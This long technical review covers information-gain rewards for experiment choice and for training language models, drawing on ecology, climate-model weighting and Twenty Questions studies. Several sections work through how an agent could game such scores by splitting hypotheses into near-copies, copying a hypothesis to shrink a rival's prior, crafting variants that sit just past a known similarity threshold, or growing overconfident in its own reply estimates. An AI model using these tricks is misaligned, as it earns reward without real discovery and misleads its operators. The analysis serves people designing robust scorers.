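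A uniform prior over variants would have penalised the theory that was the most common result more than it penalised any other. That theory's prior odds against the other three combined would have been 1 to 57 instead of 1 to 3, so the answers would have had to favour it about nineteen times as strongly to produce the same posterior.

### Noisy tests and overlapping classes

With noisy tests, a result rarely eliminates a hypothesis. The obvious extension of EC2 multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the likelihood of the result and recomputes the weights, but Chen and colleagues show that this can reward pure noise. In their example with three hypotheses, a coin toss reduces the weight by 0.18, whereas an error-free test that eliminates at least one hypothesis reduces it by only 0.112 on average. For the yeast, a coin toss would halve the probabilities of both A and B and so remove three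 quarters of the weight between them, which means an agent could get most of this reward by tossing a coin.

Their algorithm, ECED, penalises a hypothesis only if the actual result was not the most likely one under that hypothesis. It also subtracts a correction, so that a test with the same probabilities under every hypothesis scores zero. The cost guarantee covers tests with two possible results and an error rate that is the same for all hypotheses, and it weakens as the number of variants grows. With error-free tests, ECED reduces to EC2, so it would still reward the logbook.

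A hypothesis may also belong to more than one class. Suppose one treatment removes copper and zinc from the flask, and another removes zinc and detergent. We don't need to distinguish zinc from copper or from detergent, because in each case one treatment removes both. We only need to distinguish copper from detergent. No partition can express this, because zinc would have to be in one class with copper and in another with detergent.

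Javdani, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making*, replace the partition with overlapping "decision regions", each containing the hypotheses for which one particular decision would succeed. Testing stops when all remaining hypotheses fit inside one region. Their algorithm replaces edges between pairs with links among several groups of hypotheses that don't all fit inside one region. Hypotheses that succeed with exactly the same decisions form one group, and the weights use the group's total probability, so splitting a hypothesis within its group doesn't change the initial weights. Their limit on cost is (k ln(1/p_min) + 1) times the optimum, where k increases with the overlap and equals 2 for an ordinary partition. The proof uses the same faulty theorem as EC2's.

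### Whoever draws the classes controls the score

All these methods assume that someone has already defined the classes. If the agent defines them, it can split a class instead of a hypothesis. Suppose it declares each of the sixteen contaminants a separate theory without changing their combined prior. EC2 then adds edges between the contaminants, which raises the total weight from 0.25 to 0.37. If growth resumes after the nutrient test, the agent collects all 0.37, although the test can't distinguish one contaminant from another. If growth doesn't resume, it still collects 0.25. Splitting B into more classes can therefore raise the agent's reward from this test but can't lower it.

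Researchers also draw classes differently for good reasons. Golovin and colleagues included one version of prospect theory and one theory based on statistical moments such as the mean and variance. Chen and colleagues later included two of each, treating prospect theory and cumulative prospect theory as separate. If all theories start out equally probable, the prior probability of expected value theory falls from 1/4 to 1/6, and the information available from identifying the theory rises from 2 bits to 2.58. If each pair instead shares the probability of the theory it replaced, expected value theory stays at 1/4, but the available information still rises to 2.5 bits. Dividing the prior this way doesn't settle whether an experiment should be rewarded for telling the two prospect theories apart.

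Golovin and colleagues suggest putting two sets of results in the same class if they lead to the same best decision. This is sensible for an operator who knows what the experiments are for. But it needs a list of decisions and a penalty for each mistake, and whoever writes that list can divide "remove the contaminant" into sixteen decisions. When the aim is to find out which theory is true, the rule doesn't help, because the decisions are then which theory to accept.

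Classes can also come from a mechanical rule. Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Batch-Mode Deep Bayesian Active Learning via Equivalence Class Annealing*, apply one to neural networks that classify images. They sample many possible networks and treat two as rivals only if their predictions differ on enough unlabelled examples. They avoid fixed classes because two nearly identical networks can fall on opposite sides of a class boundary and make an experiment look more useful than it is. In their tests, a version with fixed classes performed worse.

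A threshold on pairs removes the borders between classes, but someone still has to set the threshold and choose the examples. Zhang and colleagues lower the threshold as the network errs less often, so pairs that counted as near-copies early on can become rivals later. This helps refine an image classifier, but it would let an agent earn more for distinctions the operator first treated as irrelevant. An agent that knows the threshold can also write variants that differ just enough to count as rivals.

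An operator can fix the classes before the agent writes any hypotheses, but this works only if they cover everything the agent might propose. A new explanation for the yeast may be a different kind of contamination or something nobody has considered. Someone then has to decide whether it belongs to an existing class or needs a new one.

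## Species counts and climate models: discounting near-copies by similarity

A scorer can rate how similar a new explanation is to each one already on the list, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical, instead of deciding whether it belongs to an existing class. Ecologists and climate scientists developed methods like this because they have to count things that are partly copies of one another. The figures for yeast hypotheses below come from applying their formulas, not from a published source.

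### Six species of barnacle

Most measures of biodiversity treat any two species as having nothing in common, so six species of barnacle count as no less diverse than six dramatically different species. Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring diversity*, correct this with a similarity matrix Z, in which the entry Z_ij is the similarity between species i and species j. Their version of entropy is

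H = −Σ p_i log2 (Zp)_i, where (Zp)_i = Σ Z_ij p_j

Here p_i is the share of individuals that belong to species i. The term (Zp)_i is the average similarity between a member of species i and an individual picked at random, so it is high for species that are abundant or similar to other abundant species. If no two species are at all similar, (Zp)_i equals p_i and the formula gives Shannon entropy.

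Leinster and Cobbold require that merging two identical species leave any such measure of diversity unchanged. The measure is also continuous, so merging two nearly identical species changes it only slightly. They illustrate this with a community of three unrelated species with shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, where new genetic evidence splits the last species into two equal halves. By a measure that depends only on the most dominant species, diversity doubles from 1.67 to 3.33 if the halves count as unrelated, but rises only to 1.75 if they count as 0.9 similar.

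For the yeast, suppose that A has a probability of 1/2, the sixteen contaminants share the other 1/2 equally, and A has nothing in common with any of them. If the contaminants are exact copies, (Zp)_i is 1/2 for every hypothesis and H is 1 bit, the same as before the split. If they are 0.9 similar to one another, (Zp)_i for each contaminant is 1/32 + 15/32 × 0.9 = 0.453, and

H = 1/2 × log2(1/0.5) + 1/2 × log2(1/0.453) = 1.07 bits

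compared with 3 bits of Shannon entropy.

This entropy belongs to a family of measures that differ in how much weight they give to rare species. A sensitivity parameter q, from 0 to infinity, sets that weight:

D = (Σ p_i (Zp)_i^(q−1))^(1/(1−q))

D is an effective number, so a community with a D of 8 is as diverse as one with eight equally common, unrelated species. Rare species matter most at q = 0, and only the most dominant species matters when q is infinite. The formula is undefined at q = 1, but its limit there is 2^H. The effective numbers for the seventeen yeast hypotheses are as follows.

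| q | Contaminants unrelated | Contaminants 0.9 similar | Contaminants identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 2.10 | 2 |
| 1 | 8 | 2.10 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.76 | 2.10 | 2 |
| Infinity | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Accounting for similarity also fixes the logical entropy, 1 − Σ p², which failed even on average when B was split. Its similarity-sensitive version is 1 − Σ p_i (Zp)_i, which ecologists call Rao's quadratic entropy. If the contaminants count as identical, the nutrient test lowers it by 0.5 whether or not B is split.

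### A smaller prize for splitting

Suppose that a scorer rewards reductions in similarity-sensitive entropy. If the contaminants are 0.9 similar to one another, the nutrient test lowers this entropy by 1.07 bits when growth resumes and by 0.93 bits when it does not. Shannon entropy fell by 3 bits in the first case and rose by 1 bit in the second. An agent that is 95% sure of A now expects a reward of 1.06 bits instead of 2.8, so it gains little by splitting B.

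Adding more contaminants barely increases the agent's expected total either. If they are all 0.9 similar, the uncertainty about which one is in the flask cannot exceed log2(1/0.9) = 0.15 bits, however many there are. The agent can therefore expect to earn less than 1.08 bits in total from settling A versus B and then identifying the contaminant. Making the variants more similar reduces this total, whereas with Shannon entropy it only slowed the agent down.

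The formula doesn't correct a bad prior. Ecologists can measure how common each species is by counting individuals, but nobody can count the flasks in which copper is the true explanation. Under a uniform prior, the expected gain from the nutrient test is still 0.32 bits, even if the contaminants are treated as identical.

### Informative tests with a negative score

Miller (2026), in *Similarity-Sensitive Entropy under Representation Change and Inference*, suggests scoring experiments by the expected reduction in this entropy. Unlike the expected reduction in Shannon entropy, this score can be negative.

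Suppose we know that the yeast was poisoned by copper, by zinc, or by brass, an alloy of the two. Brass has a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. A judge rates the similarity of brass to each of the other two as 0.9, and that of copper to zinc as 0. The entropy starts at 0.29 bits. An error-free test then shows whether the poison is brass. If it is, entropy falls to 0. If it isn't, copper and zinc are equally probable and unrelated, so entropy rises to 1 bit. The expected gain is 0.29 − 0.5 = −0.21 bits, whereas the expected gain measured with Shannon entropy is 1 bit.

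Entropy starts low because "something like brass" is a fairly good description whatever the truth is, but it no longer is if the test rules out brass. Still, an agent rewarded by this score would do better to skip the test, so the score is not a valid measure in Frankel and Kamenica's sense.

The judge's ratings are also odd, because copper and zinc should have something in common if both are so similar to brass. One natural consistency rule is that the similarity between copper and zinc must be at least the product of their similarities to brass, here 0.81. With that value, the brass test has an expected gain of +0.04 bits. *GAIT* (2019), which developed a similarity-sensitive version of mutual information, conjectured that this rule and a second technical condition on the matrix would guarantee that the expected gain is never negative. Miller disproves the conjecture with eighteen states: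 a central state that is 0.2 similar to each of the others, which are 0.045 similar to one another. But for tests that only shift probability between the central state and the other seventeen as a group, the expected gain never falls below −0.0001 bits.

According to Miller, three kinds of list are safe: those with only two hypotheses, those with sharp classes, and those where each hypothesis has a position on a line and similarity decreases exponentially with distance. With sharp classes, the score is the expected information gain about the class. Hypotheses about a coin's unknown bias could be placed on a line. The yeast list is also safe, because Miller's proof for the line also covers variants that are all equally similar to one another and unrelated to everything else. The danger arises when judges, human or AI, rate each pair separately and don't check whether the ratings are consistent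 with one another.

### Climate models with shared code

Unlike ecologists, climate scientists have a list of models but no probabilities for them. Their projections rely on archives of simulations from many institutions. The usual way to combine these was "model democracy", which weights each model equally and so amounts to a uniform prior over the list.

Sanderson, Wehner and Knutti (2017), in *Skill and independence weighting for multi-model assessments*, explain why this is hard to defend. Over 25 institutions contributed to the CMIP5 archive, and some submitted several variants of one model. Institutions also borrow components from one another. The Norwegian model NorESM1-M, for example, has the same atmosphere and land components as the American CCSM4. As a result, a popular component can get many votes.

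Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, give model i a weight proportional to

exp(−(D_i/σ_D)²) / (1 + Σ exp(−(S_ij/σ_S)²))

D_i is the distance between the model's output and observations, S_ij is the distance between the outputs of models i and j, and the sum runs over all the other models. The constants σ_D and σ_S determine how fast the terms shrink with distance. The numerator is larger for models whose output is closer to observations. Each term in the sum is a similarity score between 0 and 1, so the denominator is roughly the number of times the model appears in the archive.

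If sixteen models are all 0.9 similar to one another and unrelated to the rest, each has a denominator of 1 + 15 × 0.9 = 14.5. Ignoring performance, each gets a weight of 1/14.5, or about 0.07, and together they count as 1.10 models. Applied to the yeast, these weights give A a probability of 1/(1 + 1.10) = 48%, compared with 6% under a uniform prior. Unlike the ecologists' formula, they therefore provide a starting probability that doesn't depend much on the number of variants.

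For CMIP5, Sanderson and colleagues computed the distances between models from twelve features of the North American climate, such as seasonal rainfall and the temperature of the coldest night. The independence weights of 41 models add up to about 28. Three variants from the MPI family together count as 1.09 models, and four from the GISS family count as 1.51.

### What the weights changed

Knutti and colleagues applied their weights to Arctic sea ice in September. Some models had almost no ice in the present, while others had more ice in 2100 than satellites observe today. Under a moderate-emissions scenario, the unweighted range for 2100 was too wide to be conclusive. The weighted projection was close to ice-free, with a very likely range of zero to about 4 million square kilometres. It also had up to 2°C more warming over the central Arctic than the unweighted projection.

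Most of this change probably came from the performance term. Knutti and colleagues report that their results hardly depend on how strongly they discount similar models, so the projection is not good evidence that the discount matters.

*Model Weighting Strategy* (Sanderson and Wehner, 2017) describes how the US Fourth National Climate Assessment used the weights of Sanderson and colleagues. The weights had only a subtle effect on the average projections of temperature and rainfall, and narrowed the ranges slightly. One reason is that the skill and independence parts of the weight partly cancelled out. MPI-ESM-P, for instance, has an independence weight of only 0.36 but one of the highest skill weights, 1.54.

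Near-copies also make it harder to test such methods. Both groups treated one model as the truth and checked how well the other models, once weighted, predicted its future climate. A close relative of the "true" model would get a high weight and make the method look better than it is, so Sanderson and colleagues removed close relatives before each test. With these removed, performance weighting reduced the error by at most 9–10%. Knutti and colleagues found that keeping only one model per institution would call for weaker performance weighting, with uncertainty ranges about 20% wider.

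### Copies that push out a third hypothesis

According to Knutti and colleagues, adding a model identical to one already in the archive doesn't change the result, but this holds exactly only if no other model partly resembles the copied one.

Suppose the yeast list contains A, B and a third hypothesis C, which is 0.5 similar to B and unrelated to A. Without performance terms, A has a weight of 1, while B and C each have a weight of 1/1.5 = 0.67. Their probabilities are 43%, 29% and 29%. Now the agent splits B into sixteen exact copies. Each copy has a weight of 1/(1 + 15 + 0.5) = 1/16.5, so B's total weight rises to 16/16.5 = 0.97. But C is now 0.5 similar to sixteen hypotheses, so its weight falls to 1/(1 + 16 × 0.5) = 0.11 and its probability drops from 29% to 5%.

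An agent could therefore make a rival less probable by copying a hypothesis that resembles it. This may not matter much in an archive where nobody benefits from submitting duplicates, but it would matter a great deal for a reward. Merging exact copies before computing the weights doesn't solve the problem, because copies with a similarity of 0.99 have almost the same effect. The similarity-sensitive entropy avoids the problem if the prior is conserved, since the copies of B then share B's probability and C keeps its own. Conserving the prior again requires a record of which hypotheses came from which.

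### Choosing the scale

Someone has to choose how quickly similarity falls with distance. In the climate formula, σ_S sets this rate. Halving it lowers the similarity between the sixteen contaminants from 0.9 to 0.66 and raises their total weight from 1.10 to 1.48. At a quarter of the original σ_S their total weight is 4.2, and at an eighth it is 15.7, close to the maximum of sixteen.

Sanderson and colleagues set the scale using models whose relationships they knew. They looked for a value that would give each of n known variants a weight of about 1/n and leave models without obvious relatives, such as HadCM3, with nearly their full weight. An operator could do something similar with hypotheses: write several paraphrases of one explanation and some explanations that clearly differ, then adjust the scale until the paraphrases have a total weight of about one. This works only if the agent's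 variants resemble the operator's paraphrases and, as with any threshold, the agent doesn't know the scale.

Leinster and Cobbold compare butterflies from the canopy and the understorey of a rainforest in Ecuador. At q = 2, with all species treated as unrelated, the effective number of species is 3.7 in the canopy and 3.2 in the understorey. However, most of the canopy's butterflies belong to a single genus. If species of the same genus are given a similarity of 0.5, the numbers become 2.4 and 2.8, and the understorey is more diverse. They admit that they chose 0.5 arbitrarily, but any value above about 0.2 gives the same ranking. They answer the general charge of subjectivity by saying that diversity does depend on which characteristics someone cares about, and that setting all similarities to zero is also a choice.

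That reply is convincing for describing a forest. But when the scale affects a reward, the operator at least needs to fix it before the agent writes its list and check whether other reasonable values would change the ranking of experiments.

### Words, predictions and origins

The scorer also has to decide which kind of similarity to measure. For species, Leinster and Cobbold mention genetic and functional similarity, among others, and *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (2015) gives the example of the share of evolutionary time before two species diverged. For hypotheses, the obvious things to compare are their wording and their predictions.

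Wording is easy to compare, for instance with text embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers, but similar wording doesn't guarantee similar predictions. "The culture lacks a nutrient" and "the culture does not lack a nutrient" differ by a few words and predict opposite results. If a scorer rates them as 0.95 similar and each has a probability of 1/2, the entropy is 0.04 bits, so a test that settles the question earns almost nothing. Underrating the similarity of paraphrases inflates the reward. If an agent rewrites "a contaminant is poisoning the yeast" in sixteen ways that the scorer rates as only 0.3 similar, confirming A earns 1.77 bits instead of 1.

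A discount based on comparing predictions is harder to game, because a variant has to predict something different to avoid it. It also takes more work, because it requires deriving what each hypothesis predicts for a set of experiments. A vague hypothesis may not predict anything definite.

Similarity also depends on which experiments are used to compare the hypotheses. Climate scientists compare models on the recent past, and Sanderson and colleagues caution that a better simulation of the present doesn't necessarily mean a better projection. For rival hypotheses, past data can be useless, so similarity has to be based on experiments that nobody has run yet. A and B both explain why the yeast stopped growing, so a scorer who relied on past data would treat them as identical and give the nutrient test no reward.

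As with channel capacity, the choice of experiments determines which hypotheses count as copies. An operator who cares only about A versus B could therefore compute similarity from the nutrient test alone. Unlike a fixed set of classes, this rule can cover hypotheses that nobody thought of in advance, but it would miss a new hypothesis that makes unusual predictions only about other experiments.

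Hypotheses with the same predictions can have different origins. Knutti and colleagues worry that two independently developed models could become more similar as both approach reality, and that their formula would then penalise both models unfairly. They consider this a minor problem for now, because the models they studied are much further from the observations than duplicates are from each other. Models with similar origins can also produce different output. The models bcc-csm1-1 and bcc-csm1-1-m have the same listed components, yet Sanderson and colleagues give them weights of 0.88 and 0.90, so the pair counts as nearly two full models.

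For a discrimination reward, it may be best to base the prior on the variants' origins and the score on their predictions. Copper and zinc that arrive through separate pipes should each add to the probability of B, even if their effects are similar. But the nutrient test can't distinguish between them, so the agent shouldn't earn more for refuting both than for refuting one.

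## Language models trained to ask informative questions

When training rewards a language model for expected information gain, duplicates in the list of possible answers can affect the reward, so it matters who supplies the list. In Hartmann and colleagues' scheme, the model being trained supplies it. Kriz and colleagues fixed the list themselves before training. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, sample answers from the model but group them by meaning.

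All three use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several attempts from the same starting point and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Splitting a hypothesis would have no effect on training if it raised every attempt's reward by the same amount, but it does harm when it changes which attempt scores best.

### A model that supplies its own candidates

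Hartmann and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, to play Twenty Questions. A larger model, which training leaves unchanged, knows the secret answer and replies to the questions. Each training step starts partway through a game:

1. The model being trained suggests candidates for the secret answer, based on the game so far.
2. A filter removes candidates that conflict with earlier replies. If too few are left, the model suggests more, up to three times.
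3. The scorer draws 15 of the remaining candidates, each with equal probability.
4. The model continues the game in eight different ways, each starting with a new question. It also estimates how likely a "yes" to that question would be for each of the 15 candidates.
5. The scorer computes an information reward from these estimates and adds an outcome reward. GRPO then updates the model.

The estimate of the information gain has the same form as for the coin toss:

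EIG ≈ H(average of p_n) − average of H(p_n)

where p_n is the probability of "yes" if candidate n is the secret answer, and H is the entropy of the reply. If seven candidates certainly give "yes" and eight certainly give "no", the question is worth almost exactly 1 bit. The formula averages over both replies instead of simulating one, which reduces random error.

The outcome reward gives 5 points for a correct guess and −1 for any other question. It is a weighted sum over the new question and the next two, with later questions weighted slightly less, divided by 2.71 so that the weights add up to one. Three questions without a correct guess therefore score −1, and an immediate correct guess scores 1.85. The information reward starts only halfway through training because the models rarely made specific guesses at first.

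The table shows the percentage of games won in two categories left out of training. BED-LLM is a 2025 method that estimates information gain during the game and involves no training.

| Model and category | Before training | After training | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, animals | 7.6 | 21.0 | 19.2 |
| 7 billion, plants | 6.8 | 16.6 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion, animals | 35.0 | 39.2 | 26.4 |
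| 14 billion, plants | 11.8 | 13.6 | 21.0 |

The trained models were also at least 25 times faster than BED-LLM. On MediQ, a test in which a model questions a simulated patient, training raised the smaller model's accuracy from 46.7% to 47.6% and barely changed the larger model's.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the information reward. Hartmann and colleagues leave separating the effects of the two rewards to future work. When Kriz and colleagues trained a different model with the information reward alone, it played no better than the untrained model unless it was allowed to reason before each question. The outcome reward may therefore account for much of the gain in the table.

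### Six names for one bee

Suppose the scorer draws ten candidates. Six are names for the honey bee, such as "honeybee", "hive bee" and "Apis mellifera", and the other four are a zebra, a moose, an owl and an octopus. The model can ask "Is it a honey bee?" or "Does it have hooves?", and we assume the animal determines the answer to each question.

If each name counts as a separate candidate, the bee question has a 6 in 10 chance of a "yes" and is worth 0.97 bits, while the hooves question has a 2 in 10 chance and is worth 0.72 bits. If we merge the six names into one candidate and make the five animals equally probable, the chance of a "yes" becomes 1 in 5 for the bee question and 2 in 5 for the hooves question. The bee question is then worth 0.72 bits and the hooves question 0.97 bits, so GRPO would favour the hooves question.

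| Treatment of the six names | Bee question (bits) | Hooves question (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate candidates | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Merged, all animals equally probable | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Merged, bee keeps all six shares | 0.97 | 0.72 |

The last row matters because repetition can be informative. If the ten candidates are independent samples from the model's probability distribution, six bees mean that the model assigns the honey bee a probability of about 60%, and merging should preserve that probability. If someone asked the model for ten different animals, the number of bees mostly reflects how many names a bee has. It would then be better to start with equal probabilities for the five animals or ask the model how likely each one is.

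Removing only identical strings can make the problem worse. If the model generates "zebra" six times and six different names for the honey bee, this leaves one candidate for the zebra and six for the honey bee.

Hartmann and colleagues describe a filter for consistency but no step that merges duplicates, although their prompt for generating the 1,000 secret answers does ask for "no near-duplicates".

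### Can the model change its own reward?

The model being trained affects this reward because it generates the candidates and estimates the probability of each reply. Kriz and colleagues point out that training such a model changes both which questions it asks and what counts as an informative question.

This probably doesn't teach the model to write favourable lists on purpose. GRPO treats each reward as fixed, so it reinforces the question that earned the reward, not the list used to calculate it. The information reward also covers only the first new question, and the candidates depend on the game before that question, so a question can't improve the list used to score it. If the reward covered several questions, the model could learn to steer the game towards situations where it tends to suggest favourable candidates.

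But the same weights produce the questions, the candidates and the reply probabilities, so training on questions can also change the candidates and the probabilities. For example, the model could become overconfident about replies. "Is it cute?" is worth zero bits if every animal has a 50% chance of a "yes", but one bit if the model becomes certain of a "yes" for half the animals and a "no" for the other half. This calculation doesn't involve the larger model that answers the questions.

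### A list fixed before training

Kriz and colleagues avoid hypothesis splitting by using a fixed list of 200 animals with equal prior probabilities. A separate model, GPT-5, estimates how likely "yes", "no" and "maybe" are as answers for each animal. The model being trained is a small Gemma model that reasons before it asks. It chooses the questions and affects how the games unfold, but it can't change the list or the probabilities used to score a question.

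A fixed list can still contain duplicates. The 200 animals include both "honey bee" and "honeybee", as well as "siberian tiger" and "amur tiger", two names for the same animal. If all replies are certain, "Is it a honey bee?" is worth 0.081 bits at the start of a game. Merging the two spellings would reduce this to 0.046 bits.

Near-copies have a larger effect. Twelve of the animals are kinds of tiger, so "Is it a tiger?" is worth 0.33 bits, compared with 0.05 if the list had a single tiger. That may be appropriate in a game where the secret answer can be a Sumatran tiger, but it would train a model poorly for games where players simply think of a "tiger" or an "owl".

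The list of celebrities, which Kriz and colleagues used only for testing, combines some alternative names, such as "Samuel L. Jackson | Samuel Jackson". But in a medical version of the experiment, they did not merge synonyms when checking which test diagnoses were missing from the training list, so some diagnoses they counted as new may have been on the list under another name. Training raised the accuracy of the final diagnosis from 90.5% to 94.7% for skin diseases counted as new, and from 84.8% to 90.2% in specialties that training had not covered. Both differences are uncertain because each group had fewer than 100 cases.

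The contents of the list also matter. Kriz and colleagues trained one version on 100 varied animals and another on 100 mammals. When the list has only mammals, "Is it a mammal?" earns almost nothing, although it is a good question when the secret answer could be any animal. The version trained on mammals solved 16.7% of animal games, while the other solved 41.3%. The mammal version did worse even when the secret answer was a mammal.

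### Realised and expected rewards

Because the researchers know the secret answer in these games, they can compute the realised reward for the reply that the model actually gets:

realised reward = log2( p(reply | secret answer) / p(reply) )

Here p(reply) is the probability of the reply averaged over the current list. On the list with twelve tigers, the reward for "Is it a tiger?" is 4.06 bits if the reply is "yes" and 0.09 bits if it is "no". The expected reward equals the expected information gain, which is 0.33 bits here regardless of the reply.

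Splitting a hypothesis into exact copies that divide its prior between them doesn't change the realised reward for any reply, because both probabilities in the formula stay the same. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is also unchanged. But a laboratory can't use the reward formula, because nobody there knows the true hypothesis in advance.

The two rewards have the same average only if the secret answers follow the probabilities on the list. Kriz and colleagues show that otherwise the average realised reward is

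information gain under the true frequencies + KL(true frequencies of replies, frequencies predicted from the list)

The second term is why the agent that was 95% sure of A could expect 3.9 bits from the split yeast list under a uniform prior. Only 0.29 bits of this is information gain under the agent's own probabilities. The other 3.6 bits arise because the scorer predicts the result badly. With the expected reward, the agent would receive 0.32 bits whether or not growth resumed, so it could not gain from knowing more than the scorer. It could still raise the expected reward by splitting a minority view, as in the example with ten hypotheses.

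Kriz and colleagues trained one model with each reward. The model trained with the expected reward gained more information per question on animals (0.48 bits against 0.42) and solved more games (43.3% against 34.0%). It also did better on plants and countries, but it solved fewer celebrity games than the other model (17.3% against 23.3%). They suggest that the expected reward helps because it is less noisy. The mismatch term may also contribute, since only 100 of the 200 animals served as secret answers during training. With only one training run per reward, part of the difference may also be luck.

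### Paying for preparation

Rewards for information about the class also give no credit for a test that only makes later tests useful, a weakness Golovin and colleagues demonstrated with their coded theories. Kriz and colleagues tried a remedy in a small simulation with 32 diseases and three possible contexts. Each disease test works in only one context. Another test shows which context applies but gives no information about the disease.

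A model rewarded for the information from one test tended to choose a disease test. A model also rewarded for the information from the next test learned to check the context first. After five tests, the second model could identify the disease in 75.0% of cases, compared with 30.2% for the first.

EC2, the edge-cutting algorithm, rewards looking up an irrelevant date in a logbook, but a look-ahead reward is zero for that lookup because the date doesn't help any later test identify the disease. In ordinary Twenty Questions, however, looking ahead gained less than 0.02 bits per question, probably because there are usually good questions to ask straight away.

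### Grouping answers by meaning

Hu and colleagues train models to answer factual questions using a search engine. To score a search, they sample twelve answers from the model without the retrieved documents and twelve with them. A second model, trained to detect whether one sentence implies another, compares the answers in pairs. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, as "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein" do.

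The probability of a group is the sum of its members' probabilities, and the entropy over the groups is called semantic entropy. Farquhar and colleagues used this measure in 2024 to detect answers that language models had made up. The ten candidates, six of them bees, have an entropy of 3.32 bits if each counts as a separate answer. Their semantic entropy is 1.77 bits, because the six bees form one group with a probability of 60%.

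This kind of grouping can put paraphrases together and keep opposites apart, but it leaves many variants separate. Copper poisoning implies poisoning by a contaminant, but not the other way round. An agent that splits B into sixteen contaminants would therefore get sixteen groups, even though they all predict the same result for the nutrient test.

The obvious reward for a search would be the drop in semantic entropy. Hu and colleagues reject it for training because a misleading document can make the model confident in a wrong answer, which also lowers entropy. They use the change in the log probability of the correct group instead:

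gain = log p(correct group, with documents) − log p(correct group, without documents)

For a model that updates by Bayes' rule, this is the same quantity as the realised reward above, and calculating it also requires knowing the correct answer. Splitting a wrong answer doesn't affect it as long as the correct group keeps its probability. In one example, the question was whether *Instinct* and *Popular Mechanics* are both magazines. The search returned a page about a song called "Instinct", and the gain was −0.915, so the probability of the correct answer fell by about 60% if the logarithms are natural.

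Sampling may still introduce duplicates. The algorithm, as described, treats each of the twelve samples as a separate member of its group. Suppose the correct answer always has the same wording, with a probability of 1/4 before the search and 3/4 afterwards. It would typically appear in three of the twelve samples before the search and nine after. Its true gain is log2(3), or 1.58 bits. If the sum includes the probability of every sample, duplicates included, the gain becomes log2((9 × 3/4) / (3 × 1/4)) = 3.17 bits, twice the true value. Counting each distinct wording once would prevent this.

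The full reward is 1 for a correct final answer plus 0.6 times the average gain per search. A model with 3 billion parameters trained with this reward answered 34.6% of questions correctly on average across seven benchmarks, compared with 29.9% when the gain had a weight of zero. Weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1 gave 32.7%, 31.5%, 30.4% and 32.0%. All of these beat a weight of zero, but accuracy varies so irregularly with the weight that the advantage of 0.6 is probably partly luck. Computing the gain made training take 1.9 times as long. Hu and colleagues didn't test the same reward without grouping, so we can't tell from their results whether merging duplicates helped.

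### A machine with 32 possible explanations

Even a short list of hypotheses that researchers write out by formula can contain duplicates. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, participants had to work out which of four objects switch on a machine. Any one of the relevant objects is enough under the "or" rule, while the "and" rule requires all of them. Participants chose which combinations to test and when to stop.

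Of the 51 adults who explored an "or" machine themselves, 48 found both the objects and the rule. With an "and" machine, 34 of 51 did. GPT-5 did best of six language models, getting all 24 "or" machines and 22 of 24 "and" machines right. DeepSeek's reasoning model also got every "or" machine right but only 8 of 24 "and" machines.

The researchers conclude that even strong models generally do worse than the top human performers on "and" machines, but they define top performers as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-5's success rate on these machines was 92%, well above the average adult's 67%.

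Another group of adults proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's tests. On "and" machines, only 12% of them identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who only watched another person's tests and 69% of those who saw the results of their own. Planning a good experiment seems to help people little if they don't see its result.

The study uses the version-space score only to analyse behaviour, not to train the models. It lists 32 hypotheses, one for each combination of the 16 possible sets of objects and the two rules.

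Some of the 32 hypotheses are duplicates. If only object 1 matters, "any relevant object" and "all relevant objects" describe the same machine. The same is true of the other three objects, so at most 28 hypotheses differ in their predictions. If no object matters, the machine might never switch on under either rule, which leaves 27. Alternatively, the "all" rule could count as always satisfied when no object is relevant, in which case the machine is always on and the number stays at 28.

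The duplicates have only a small effect here. If the machine switches on when a participant tests object 1 alone, the score is log2(32/9) = 1.83 bits on the full list and log2(27/8) = 1.75 bits on the list of 27. Exactly two objects mattered on the machines that the models explored, so enough tests could reduce the list to one hypothesis, for a total of 5 bits. If only one object had mattered, two identical hypotheses would have remained after any number of tests, and the total would have stopped at 4 bits.

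## AutoDiscovery: counting surprising findings and removing duplicates

*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) that explores a dataset without a set question to answer, unlike a model playing Twenty Questions. The system is given the dataset, a description of the data and a budget of hypotheses to test. A language model proposes an experiment and a hypothesis about its result, and other LLM agents write the analysis code, correct errors and summarise the output. AutoDiscovery then scores the finding by whether it reversed the model's belief in the hypothesis.

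Ai2 released a hosted version in February 2026. According to Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026), researchers had generated over 46,000 hypotheses with it by late May. Each hypothesis uses one of the user's credits, so a duplicate takes a credit that could have gone to a new idea.

### When a finding counts as surprising

Before the analysis, AutoDiscovery asks the model n times whether the hypothesis is true. The answers can vary because the model's output is partly random. After the analysis, it asks n more times with the results in the prompt. With GPT-4o, n was 30. We write k_prior for the number of "true" answers before the analysis and k_post for the number afterwards.

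AutoDiscovery represents the model's belief with a Beta distribution, which spreads probability over the numbers from 0 to 1. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a/(a + b) and becomes narrower as a and b grow. Starting from the uniform distribution, Beta(1, 1), the formulas are

before: Beta(1 + k_prior, 1 + n − k_prior)

after: Beta(1 + k_prior + k_post, 1 + (n − k_prior) + (n − k_post))

Suppose the model answers "true" 24 times out of 30 before the analysis and 3 times out of 30 afterwards. The mean belief falls from 25/32 = 0.78 to 28/62 = 0.45.

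"Bayesian surprise" is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these two distributions. The search uses a cruder score, which is 1 if the mean crosses 1/2 and 0 otherwise. (Moving to or from exactly 1/2 also counts as crossing.) The example therefore counts as one surprising finding, and would count the same if the belief had fallen to 0.49.

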